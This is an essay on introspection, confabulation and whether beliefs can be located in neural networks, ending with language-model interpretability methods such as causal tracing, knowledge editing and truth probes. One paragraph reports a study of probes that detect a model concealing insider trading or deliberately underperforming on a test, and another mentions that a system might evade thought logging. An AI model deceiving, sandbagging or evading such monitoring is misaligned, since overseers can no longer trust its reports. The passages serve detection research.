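Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different objection in a 2014 critical review of claims about unconscious influences on decisions. They argued that a fair test of awareness must ask about what drove the decision. Position probably affected the shoppers only indirectly. If a shopper compares each pair with the best so far, and switches whenever the new one seems at least as good, she will tend to choose the last pair. She would be judging quality at every step, so she could be right to deny that she chose by position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues similarly that sceptics ask people about the causes of a decision process when they should test introspection on the process itself.

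These objections make the shoppers' denials more reasonable, but the explanations the shoppers gave are still inadequate. The four pairs of stockings were identical, so the knit of one pair cannot explain why anyone preferred it to the others.

### A split-brain patient

It is easier to tell that an explanation is false when the experimenter controls the cause. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux had this control in a trial they reported in 1978 with a patient known as P.S. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left half produces speech. The trial went as follows:

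1. P.S. looked at the centre of a screen. The experimenters briefly showed a chicken's claw on the right, which reached only his left hemisphere, and a snowy scene on the left, which reached only his right hemisphere.
2. He then looked at a set of pictures and pointed to the ones that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel.
3. The experimenters asked him why. His left hemisphere, which had to produce the answer, had information about both choices but none about the snow.
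4. He replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

P.S. sincerely gave a false account of why he had done something, which is called *confabulation*. Gazzaniga later proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes sense of a person's actions using whatever information it has.

The trial is strong evidence that someone can give a fluent, false reason without feeling that they are guessing. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in other people, because few patients have had this operation and, in an intact brain, the information about the snow would normally have reached the left hemisphere. NEJM, the medical publisher, mentioned Gazzaniga's interpreter when it described a Swedish experiment on people who had not had brain surgery.

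### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). After six of the choices, the experimenter slid a photograph across the table and asked the person why they had chosen it. In three of these cases, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden card to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected.

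Two people saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 experienced 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them immediately, or 13 per cent. The researchers then interviewed everyone, explained the trick and let those who said they had noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. Even counting these later detections, people noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a swap.

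Most people therefore explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so it can't have been their reason for the original choice. Others described the face they had chosen, for example praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

Raters found the explanations people gave after swaps as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave after ordinary choices. Johansson and colleagues thought that a radical reading of this result would cast suspicion on the ordinary explanations too. But the similarity is weak evidence for that, since people would probably talk about hair, eyes and smiles whether or not they knew why they liked a face.

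Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no research programme had continued Nisbett and Wilson's work, and offered choice blindness as a way to continue it. They repeated the experiment with 80 people and found a detection rate of 27.5 per cent. In 2005 they had been sure that most people would spot the swaps immediately if they knew to look for them. But Vogel later found, in a thesis, that people still missed false feedback about their choices after being told to detect it.

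People can also make the reverse mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it by making a wrong movement. This suggests that people judge what they chose partly from what they remember doing.

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the method to moral opinions in 2012. They had 160 people fill in a questionnaire, then used a paper trick to reverse the meaning of two of the statements people had responded to. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original answers. In a similar study before the Swedish election of 2010, the researchers altered the answers of 162 voters on issues that divided the left from the right. The voters detected no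 more than 22 per cent of the alterations, and 92 per cent accepted the altered overall score.

In later experiments by the same group, people's political attitudes moved towards the altered answers, and some of the change lasted at least a week. This fits another interpretation of choice blindness, in which the swap changes what people prefer. If so, someone who praises the dark hair of the woman in the photograph may be giving a true reason for liking her now, even though they are wrong about which photograph they chose a few seconds earlier.

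### Guided recall

Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues suspected that people could know more about their choices if someone helped them remember. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux et al., 2013), they repeated the face experiment with three swaps for each person. In two of them, the experimenter handed over the photograph and asked for reasons as usual, and people noticed the swap about as rarely as before.

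In the remaining case, the experimenter returned the photograph face down and interviewed the person before she looked at it. The interviewer asked what she saw, heard and felt as she began to choose. Whenever she started to justify the choice or talk about her tastes in general, the interviewer led her back to that moment. After these interviews, people detected the swap 80 per cent of the time.

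So people often retain more about a choice than they use when they explain it casually. But the result doesn't show that the reasons people gave in the interview were true, because the researchers could check only whether people noticed the swap. The interview also gave people time to rehearse the original face while the photograph was out of sight, and better memory for the face could explain much of the improvement. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that people might report their thinking accurately after coaching in introspection, though they thought such procedures had little to do with ordinary life.

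### How people weigh the features of a choice

A further problem with these experiments is that nobody made enough similar choices for a researcher to calculate how he or she had decided. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, published in 2025, had each person choose 100 times between two homes to rent. A table described the homes by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the simplest model of such choices, each home has a value

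*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

where each *x* is the home's score on one feature, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight that the person gives to that feature. Suppose that someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20 and everything else nothing. A very large home with a terrible kitchen scores 1 and 0 on these features, so its value is 0.75. A medium-sized home with an excellent kitchen scores 0.5 and 1, so its value is 0.375 + 0.20 = 0.575. She will choose the large home. Working backwards from her 100 choices, a computer can estimate the weights that predict them best.

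Earlier studies had assumed that everyone added up all the features in this way. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding by a single feature, and found that only about 40 per cent of people used the full sum.

Afterwards, people reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of choices between homes, and 0.57 in a study of choices between real films. Each figure comes from roughly 240 people. Many of those choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving out everyone who did so lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

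The researchers then ran a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. They showed each observer all the choices one person had made and paid the observer for estimating that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices.

The observers' lower scores contradict Nisbett and Wilson, because they imply that the choosers had information that wasn't available from common theories or from the choices themselves. The high correlations alone do not, since Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people would be accurate about prominent and plausible influences. Many specialists would not have expected such accuracy. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to forecast the average correlation for homes, and their mean forecast was 0.44. *Self-Interpretability*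 (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) applies a related test to language models.

The conditions favoured accurate reports. Morris and colleagues told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table listed every feature people would later have to rate. The researchers did not ask about influences like the position of a home on the screen, so their results are compatible with the stocking experiment. People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and their own ratings of how well they understood themselves did not predict it.

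### Inference or observation

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people are directly aware of their sensations, mental images and inner speech, but have to infer their beliefs, intentions and decisions, with the same ability they use to interpret other people. If the words "too much debt" go through the officer's mind as she reads a file, she takes them to express her judgment. She does this so quickly that she seems to know the judgment directly. Carruthers still accepts that people often know their own minds better than others do.

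This would explain why confabulating feels no different from telling the truth. P.S. saw his left hand pointing at a shovel, and the people in the Swedish experiment were given a photograph as the one they had chosen. Each drew a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence. Carruthers goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, who thought that people have direct access to much of the content of their minds.

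The choosers' advantage over the observers seems to support the competing view, that people observe some of their mental processes and not others. But Carruthers can say that the choosers made a better-informed inference. A person choosing a home might remember that she looked at size first, or that she felt disappointed when she saw the kitchen, and the observers had no such evidence.

Morris and colleagues think introspection is the more likely explanation, but they concede that their experiments don't rule out inference. They tested one version of the inference explanation, that people know their weights from similar past choices, and found that people with more experience choosing homes or films were no more accurate. They also suggest an experiment in which subtle visual cues would change how people choose. If people could report the change, that would be hard to explain by their general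 beliefs about themselves, but it would be less decisive against Carruthers's view, since they might have noticed where they were looking.

This dispute affects how we should explain accurate reports more than which reports we should trust. On either view, people can be right about considerations that passed through their minds and are likely to be wrong about influences that never came to mind.

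### Wrong causes and real reasons

The experiments support some kinds of report better than others. People can say fairly accurately how much they cared about the features they were comparing, at least over many similar choices. When they deny that something like position affected them, their denial is very weak evidence that it didn't. Their explanations of a single choice are harder to assess. P.S. and the people shown swapped photographs gave false explanations, but only after surgery or a trick had deprived them of information that people normally have.

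None of this shows that people act without reasons. Suppose a shopper examines the pair of stockings on the right last, and it seems slightly softer to her as a result. She chooses it because she wants the best pair and believes this one is softer. The belief is false, and the order in which she looked caused it, but it is still her reason. If she says she chose the pair for its softness, she reports her reason correctly but leaves out what caused her belief. Alternatively, she may have had no opinion about softness until the interviewer asked, in which case her explanation is a confabulation. The stocking experiment can't distinguish these cases, because she would say the same thing in both.

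P.S. did not report his reason correctly, although his act had a sensible explanation. His left hand chose a shovel because a shovel goes with snow, but he could not say so because the information about the snow had not reached the hemisphere that speaks.

The findings of Morris and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the idea that people make up all their reasons afterwards. People's answers about what they cared about closely matched the weights behind their previous hundred choices, and matched them better than the guesses of a paid observer who had seen every choice.

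The credit officer also makes many similar decisions from a list of features, so she can probably say fairly accurately how much an applicant's debts usually matter to her. She is unlikely to know whether she is stricter at lunchtime. Her contempt for the applicant's neighbourhood is a harder case because, as Morris and colleagues point out, people may be motivated not to notice or admit social biases in their choices. Their method also relies on many decisions, so they could not use it to check what she says about this one refusal.

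## Whether beliefs can be found inside a trained network, from 1981

The credit officer's record can't show which of two motives produced a single refusal, and her own account may be mistaken. Examining her brain might settle the matter if each motive is a separate state that was either active or inactive when she refused. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that science will probably find no such states, because beliefs and desires belong to a false theory. Philosophers call this view *eliminativism*.

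### A theory due for replacement

Churchland first argues that folk psychology is a theory with laws. Physicists attribute numbers to objects and connect them by arithmetic. For example, an object of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. Similarly, people attribute propositions to one another and connect them by logic. Someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q* unless she is confused or distracted. Someone who fears that *p* wants *p* to be false. If these are laws of a theory, the theory could be wrong, and beliefs, fears and desires might not exist.

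He then makes three complaints about the theory. First, it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, creativity or how someone catches a ball on the run. It does especially badly with learning in babies and animals, because it treats learning as storing propositions, and a brain has to learn to handle propositions in the first place. Second, the theory has stagnated. People once used it to explain the wind and the sea by anger and fury. They now apply it only to humans and the higher animals, and even there they explain behavior hardly better than Sophocles did. Third, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience are growing into a single account of human beings that has no place for beliefs and desires.

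Many philosophers answered the last complaint with *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. On this view, nobody should expect beliefs to match up with kinds of brain tissue. Churchland replies that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way. Alchemists explained the shine of metals by a spirit called mercury. When chemistry threatened this theory, they could have said that "ensouled by mercury" only meant being disposed, for example, to shine and to melt when heated, whatever the substance was made of. This would have protected alchemy from chemistry without making it a better theory.

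Horgan and Woodward gave the main reply in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay* (1985). They point out that nobody can tell in advance which facts a theory ought to explain. Critics once demanded that theories of light explain facts that belong to the physiology of the eye, and this held optics back. Sleep and ball-catching may likewise need a different theory from deliberate action. Psychologists have also built successful theories of memory and perception using concepts much like belief.

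On stagnation, they argue that people's explanations have changed, for example by appealing more to unconscious motives and to circumstances. A theory that changes slowly can still be true. For thousands of years, people have correctly judged that a falling rock broke a pot.

Horgan and Woodward answer the third complaint with Davidson's view that each mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions. If Davidson is right, the officer's belief can be a real event in her brain, with all the effects we attribute to it, even though neuroscience has no general category that corresponds to beliefs. They note that Churchland never mentions this possibility.

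This reply shows that beliefs could exist even if they don't reduce to neuroscience. The parallel with alchemy is also weaker than it looks, since alchemists couldn't predict anything as specific as Fodor's walk through an airport. But Davidson's view requires that something in the brain be the officer's belief about the applicant's debts, and a brain might be organised so that nothing in it was a good candidate.

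### A network that judged sixteen propositions

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built a small artificial network to illustrate this possibility. *Connectionism* is the programme of modelling thought with networks of simple units. (William Ramsey is a different person from Frank Ramsey, who worked out how to measure beliefs from choices.)

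Ramsey and colleagues begin by conceding that a theory can be badly wrong about things that do exist. Copernicus rejected Ptolemy's theory of the planets without concluding that planets did not exist. Chemists, however, decided that phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, did not exist, because nothing in the new chemistry was enough like it. No precise rule separates these cases. The best one can do is look in the new theory for something the old term might refer to, which Ramsey and colleagues admit is a judgment call.

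What would a belief have to be like? They attribute to common sense a set of claims that they call *propositional modularity*:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, and he may have forgotten nothing else.
- Beliefs have meaning, and they have their effects because of what they mean. People who believe that snow will delay the train, and learn that it is snowing, expect a delay.
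- Beliefs act as separate causes. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and returned by the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have reached this conclusion from the fact about the hotel, the fact about the train or both, and common sense assumes that there is usually an answer.

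The same goes for desires. Alice wants to send some email and to talk to her assistant, and she could do both at the office. On a given day, she may go because of only one of these desires, as with the officer's two motives.

Older computer models of memory fit this picture. In a *semantic network*, each stored proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts in it, so a programmer can delete one proposition and check whether a particular search activated it. Ramsey and colleagues wanted a model without such nodes. Their Network A had 16 input units, 4 hidden units between input and output, and 1 output unit. The input for each proposition was a string of 16 ones and zeros. For "Dogs have fur", the first eight digits, 11000011, stood for dogs and the last eight, 00001111, for having fur.

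They trained the network on sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten true and six false. Training adjusted all the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified some propositions that were not in its training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

If every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, the trained network consists of 73 numbers: 64 weights into the hidden units, 4 weights out of them and 5 biases. Each number helps determine the answers to many propositions, and each answer depends on many numbers, so no single number is the belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition played a part in its judgment of another.

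They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would add one node, but the two networks' weights differed in many places, and no part of the difference was identifiable as the new belief. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but these networks have nothing in common when described in terms of weights and units. A scientist who described minds as networks of this kind would therefore have no way to group together everyone who believes that dogs have fur, as we ordinarily do when we make predictions about them.

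Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if the best theory of human memory turns out to be a network like this, then beliefs do not exist. The network must spread information widely over its weights, its individual hidden units must have no meaning of their own, and it must describe thinking itself, not just the hardware that carries it out. If it only implemented a semantic network, as a chip implements a program, the beliefs would still exist in the semantic network. Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether the best theory will meet these conditions.

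They also considered where in the network beliefs might be. Each proposition produces its own pattern of activation in the four hidden units, so the pattern could be the belief. But a pattern lasts only while the network handles that input, whereas people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials while thinking about something else. The belief could instead be a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, but all the dispositions rest on the same weights, so it is hard to see how one could be active while another was idle. Finally, a code that nobody has noticed might store propositions separately. They conceded that they could not rule this out and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they did not think the mere possibility mattered until someone had evidence for it.

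### Does a belief need a part of its own?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity and that such networks have no separate part for each proposition. She denies that the two conflict, because a state can have effects without being a separate part at the level below. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics and causes the disease, even though the chemical structure that realises it may not be a significant unit for biochemists.

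She adds that common sense includes no view about how beliefs are realised. By the age of six or seven, children are competent at explaining people in terms of beliefs and desires, but there is no evidence that they have opinions about the mind's internal organisation. Only a bizarre discovery would refute such explanations, for example that most people were robots whose movements Martians controlled remotely. On this reading, no discovery about a network's weights could show that there are no beliefs.

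That seems right about what people mean by "belief", but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Ramsey and colleagues worried more that everything stored in the same weights would always act together than that a distributed representation would have no effects. If everything did act together, nothing would make it true that Clouseau used the fact about the train and not the one about the hotel.

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) disputed this step, which assumes that if the connections encoding one representation are active, everything else they encode is active too. They offered a working counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple network in which one can add or remove a single representation even though it is spread over the network.

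A made-up case with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose that a network answers a question coded as (*x*₁, *x*₂) by computing

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Let the weights be 2 and 1, and let there be two questions, coded (1, 1) and (1, −1). The answers are 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. Both weights contribute to both answers, so neither weight belongs to one question. But the pair of weights is also a sum of two patterns:

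(2, 1) = (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5)

The pattern (1.5, 1.5) supplies the whole answer to the question (1, 1), since 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, and adds 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 to the answer to (1, −1). The other pattern does the reverse. Each pattern is spread over every weight in the network, but each answer depends on only one pattern. Replacing (1.5, 1.5) with (2.5, 2.5) would change the answer to (1, 1) from 3 to 5. Both weights would change, to 3 and 2, but the answer to (1, −1) would still be 1.

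A defender of the 1990 argument can say that such patterns aren't truly distributed, because they are separate parts under another description. But then finding that every weight contributes to every answer isn't enough to show that there are no separate parts. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that such a hidden code might exist.

The example is easy to divide up because the two questions don't interfere. If a third question is added, coded (1, 0), the same edit changes its answer from 2 to 3. Two weights can't keep three questions independent, and Network A handled sixteen propositions with only four hidden units, which were also non-linear. So it may not be possible to divide up Network A in this way.

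Andy Clark proposed looking at the hidden units' activations across all of a network's inputs, rather than at its weights. Two networks with quite different weights might group their inputs alike, and this shared grouping could be what those who believe that dogs have fur have in common. But the activations change gradually during training, so anyone who accepts the proposal needs to explain when the network starts to have the belief.

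Dennett thinks the internal arrangement hardly matters, because attributing a belief only summarises a pattern in behaviour. A drawback of this view is that there may be no fact about which of two desires led Alice or the officer to act. Egan objects that people plainly treat beliefs as causes when they say someone gave up smoking "because" she thought it was harming her.

Dennett was also among the critics who doubted that such networks could grow from a few dozen propositions to the thousands that a person knows. Language models, which are far larger than Network A but learn in the same general way, have removed this doubt. They also make part of the 1990 condition unnecessary, because we can ask whether a language model has states of its own that resemble beliefs even if it is not an accurate theory of human memory.

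### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for stored facts by damaging a model's processing and testing which parts could restore the answer. The models they studied are now old and small. Their method, called *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching. Chalmers (2025) describes it in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* using the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researchers corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then put back some of the activations from a normal run and measure how far "Paris" recovers.

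Restoring activations at the end helped most, as expected, because the answer is nearly ready by then. The more interesting result was that restoring certain activations in the middle layers also made a large difference.

Meng and colleagues then edited the model. They treated the weights of one middle layer as a memory that takes in a subject and gives out facts about it. As in the example with two weights, they calculated a change that would produce "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower while disturbing other answers as little as possible. Afterwards the model completed the sentence with "Rome" and also gave related answers, such as advising people to fly to Rome to see the tower. This looks like replacing one belief, which Ramsey and colleagues had thought impossible in such a network.

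The change was less like a new belief than it first seemed. Chalmers cites later tests in which the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would not need to learn separately that Rome had a famous iron tower. The method also seemed to act on words more than on their meanings, since it handled "cheese" and the French "fromage" separately.

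*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reported a further problem. The tracing results for a fact gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit, although edits should work best where tracing points if that is where the model stores the fact. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. So a successful edit isn't evidence that the fact was stored at the place the researchers changed. The edit may have overridden the fact from somewhere else, as a bank could change a clerk's answer by telling her to ignore a file instead of altering it.

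*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) set a higher standard for implanted facts. It tested whether the model applied a new claim to questions several steps removed from it, whether the model kept to the claim when challenged, and whether a probe could distinguish the claim from the model's ordinary knowledge. Targeted edits of the kind Meng and colleagues used did badly on these tests. Training the model on many artificial documents written as if the claim were true often worked, although claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

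These results may count more against the idea of changing one belief alone than against the idea of belief itself. Egan had pointed out that if Henry forgets he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that nobody can call him. People ordinarily expect a real belief to have many consequences, so it isn't surprising that a narrow edit fails to produce a real belief and that broader training does better.

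### The search for a truth direction

Another approach uses probes to try to read what a model takes to be true. In two studies that Chalmers discusses, the researchers knew what was true because they controlled a miniature world. Belinda Li and colleagues (2021) gave a network sentences about objects and their locations and recovered from its activations whether, for example, the chest contained the key. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on moves in the board game Othello and recovered which squares held black or white pieces.

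In the Othello study, the researchers also changed the activations so that the probe read a white piece where there had been a black one, and the network then made moves that suited the altered board. So the network was using those activations as information about that square.

Outside such worlds, a probe trained on labelled examples learns what its trainers believe to be true, and a model might know better. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. The researchers adjust the activations to remove the average difference between "yes" statements and "no" statements. They then look for a direction in the activations that gives the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with the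 lowest possible value of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

averaged over all pairs. The left-hand term is for consistency: it is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term is for confidence, and it is needed because a probe could satisfy the other by answering 0.5 to everything.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
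| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

On ten sets of questions and six models, this method was on average 4 per cent more accurate than the models' own answers. It doesn't show which end of the direction means "true", because swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ leaves the total unchanged.

The formula also has no term for truth. A probe can satisfy it perfectly by tracking any property that exactly one statement in each pair has. That property could be that most people believe the statement, or that a particular character in the text would say it. A low total therefore can't show that the probe has found the model's beliefs.

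Levinstein and Herrmann pressed this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) and also tested probes. Some probes trained on labelled sentences did well on new sentences of the same form but failed when the sentences contained "not". Probes made by contrast-consistent search could reach a low total loss and still separate true statements from false ones poorly. A probe that classifies both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true has probably learned something that accompanies truth in its training sentences.

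*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers an explanation for the early failures. In several models, it found one direction that separates true from false sentences, whether plain or negated, and another that reverses when a sentence is negated. Suppose true sentences score +1 on the general direction and false ones −1. On the other direction, plain sentences get the same scores and negated sentences get the opposite ones. A probe trained only on plain sentences may add the two scores, giving +2 to plain truths, −2 to plain falsehoods and 0 to every negated sentence. Training on both kinds of sentence lets the probe separate the directions. So the early failures showed only that those probes had not isolated a general representation of truth, not that the models lacked one.

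Probes can also help detect deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested them on a model that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. The best probe caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive responses when its threshold was set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The researchers still thought this too unreliable as a defence. Such a probe also doesn't directly measure belief, since it could succeed by detecting that the model is preparing to deceive, without detecting what the model takes to be true.

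### When a representation counts as a belief

Settling these disputes requires a standard for when a probe has found something like a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that what the model represents as true is mostly true, at least on subjects where it had good evidence. *Coherence* requires the representations to fit together logically. For example, a model that gives "it is raining" a probability of 0.7 should give "it is not raining" about 0.3. *Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects and kinds of sentence, and the probes that failed on negation did badly on this requirement. *Use* requires the representation to affect what the model does.

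The accuracy and coherence criteria resemble Davidson's principle of charity and carry the same risk: the interpreter's method may supply some of the order it seems to find. Contrast-consistent search selects a direction for its coherence over pairs of statements, so coherence on those pairs is not evidence about the model. Researchers have to test forms of coherence that the probe was not trained to produce, such as coherence across statements joined by "and" or "or". The Othello network does well on accuracy and use, but its subject is too narrow to test uniformity much.

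Chalmers connects the methods to older theories of what gives an inner state its content. According to *information* theories, a state represents what it reliably varies with, as some cells in the visual system represent edges because they respond to edges. According to *use* theories, a state represents whatever makes sense of its effects. If strengthening a pattern makes a system look for cats, that is evidence the pattern represents cats. Probes mostly supply evidence about what a state varies with, while causal tracing relies almost entirely on the state's effects.

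Neither kind of evidence seems sufficient. Evidence from information works well for perception but badly for abstract ideas such as democracy, which no particular stimulus accompanies. Evidence from use often leaves several interpretations open, as in the example of the woman's umbrella. This is a good reason to give more weight to studies that combine a probe with an intervention.

### Concepts are not enough

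Much work on language models aims to list the concepts active in a model, for example with tools called sparse autoencoders. Chalmers argues that even a complete list can't explain a system's behaviour. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either. A loan system might believe that banks often refuse people from a certain group, or it might have the goal of refusing them, and these would call for very different responses. He therefore proposes *propositional interpretability*, which would identify both the proposition and the system's attitude towards it.

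Some researchers have begun to recover whole propositions from a model's activations. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to find names and another to find countries. They used a third to match each name with its country, based on a part of the activations that takes matching values when the model links two things. With these probes, they could tell that the model represented Greg as living in Italy, not just that the text mentioned Greg and Italy. The method works only for kinds of proposition that the researchers chose in advance.

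Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, an automatic record of a system's most important attitudes as they change. His example, for a system playing chess, comes to this:

- Goal: win the game.
- Judgment, held with probability 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.
- Action: move the queen to f8.

No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that *p* arguably also believes that *p* or *q*, for every *q*. The log would have to be limited, perhaps to attitudes that are active at the time. In a neural network, Chalmers locates active attitudes in the activations and standing beliefs in the weights. This distinction helps with the 1990 objection that activation patterns don't last, because they don't need to if they are only the active form of a belief stored in the weights.

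He also describes an extension, *reason logging*, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped to produce it. This would answer Davidson's question, since the log would link the officer's refusal to her worry about debt, her contempt for the neighbourhood, or both. Such a log is out of reach for people because nobody has the complete physical knowledge that Lewis imagined in the case of Karl. Developers already have nearly all the computational facts about an artificial network, but they lack a complete theory of which attitudes those facts determine.

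The most obvious objection is that AI systems have no minds and so have no beliefs to log. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using *generalised propositional attitudes*, which need not be mental. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. These attitudes can also have contents that are unlike sentences, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings. Bennett would object to including the thermostat, because one mechanical rule already covers everything it does. The wider notion makes it easier to say that a system has attitudes, but less informative to say so.

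An eliminativist could object that belief and desire are the wrong categories for machines, even if they suit people. Chalmers agrees that they are crude and may need replacing with more exact ones, but thinks any useful explanation will need something like goals and models of the world. In principle, one could predict a system's output from its algorithm alone, but people could hardly follow such an explanation, and it would leave out why the system acted and what different systems have in common. Chalmers doesn't claim that explanations by attitudes are always better, and accepts that predictions from the algorithm will often be more accurate.

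Another difficulty is that the contents of attitudes may depend on the world outside the system. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid that people call "water" is a different chemical from our water. Their thoughts about "water" would be about that chemical, even if everything in their heads matched ours. Chalmers suggests including facts about the environment when they are known, and otherwise using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which usually explain behaviour just as well.

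Language models also give different answers to the same question depending on its wording. Chalmers replies that people make mistakes too, and that a model that consistently gives the same answer can reasonably count as having a belief, true or false. Where the answer varies with the wording, the model may be in an intermediate state, as people sometimes are. This is plausible, but a log entry would then often need to record the circumstances in which it holds.

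He presents thought logging as a project of several decades and admits that a sophisticated system might evade it. The bigger gap at present is in which attitudes the methods can detect. Those he reviews find states that resemble beliefs, but he sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals, because researchers would first need independent information about a system's goals.

### What is left of the 1990 argument

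The argument is still valid, because it only states what would follow if the mind were a network with no separable beliefs. But there is now less reason to think that networks trained in this way have none. Ramsey and colleagues inferred this from the fact that every weight contributes to many answers. The same is true of language models and the Othello network, yet researchers have found patterns in their activations that carry particular contents. In the best cases, altering these patterns changes the network's behaviour in the appropriate way. This is a good deal of evidence for the hidden code, at least for active states. The evidence for standing beliefs is much weaker, because edits to the weights have either been narrow and fragile or come from extensive retraining.

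It also makes sense to ask which of two representations a network used, though Ramsey and colleagues had denied this. Suppose that a language model reads Clouseau's evidence and concludes that the butler is lying. A researcher who had found how the model represents the closed hotel and the cancelled train could alter each representation separately. If the conclusion changed only when the train's representation was altered, the model had relied on the train. The test could still mislead, because removing one piece of evidence might lead the model to use the other, just as Alice might have gone to the office for her email if she had not wanted to see her assistant. The researcher would also have to check what each representation was doing in the original run.

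None of this is direct evidence about people. The 1990 argument was about human memory, and an artificial network with separable states shows only that distributed storage doesn't rule them out. Churchland's larger prediction, that better categories will replace belief and desire, also remains open. If researchers eventually explain language models by refined successors to belief and desire, philosophers could call the result an improved account of belief or the elimination of belief, and the examples of the planets and phlogiston give no exact rule for choosing.

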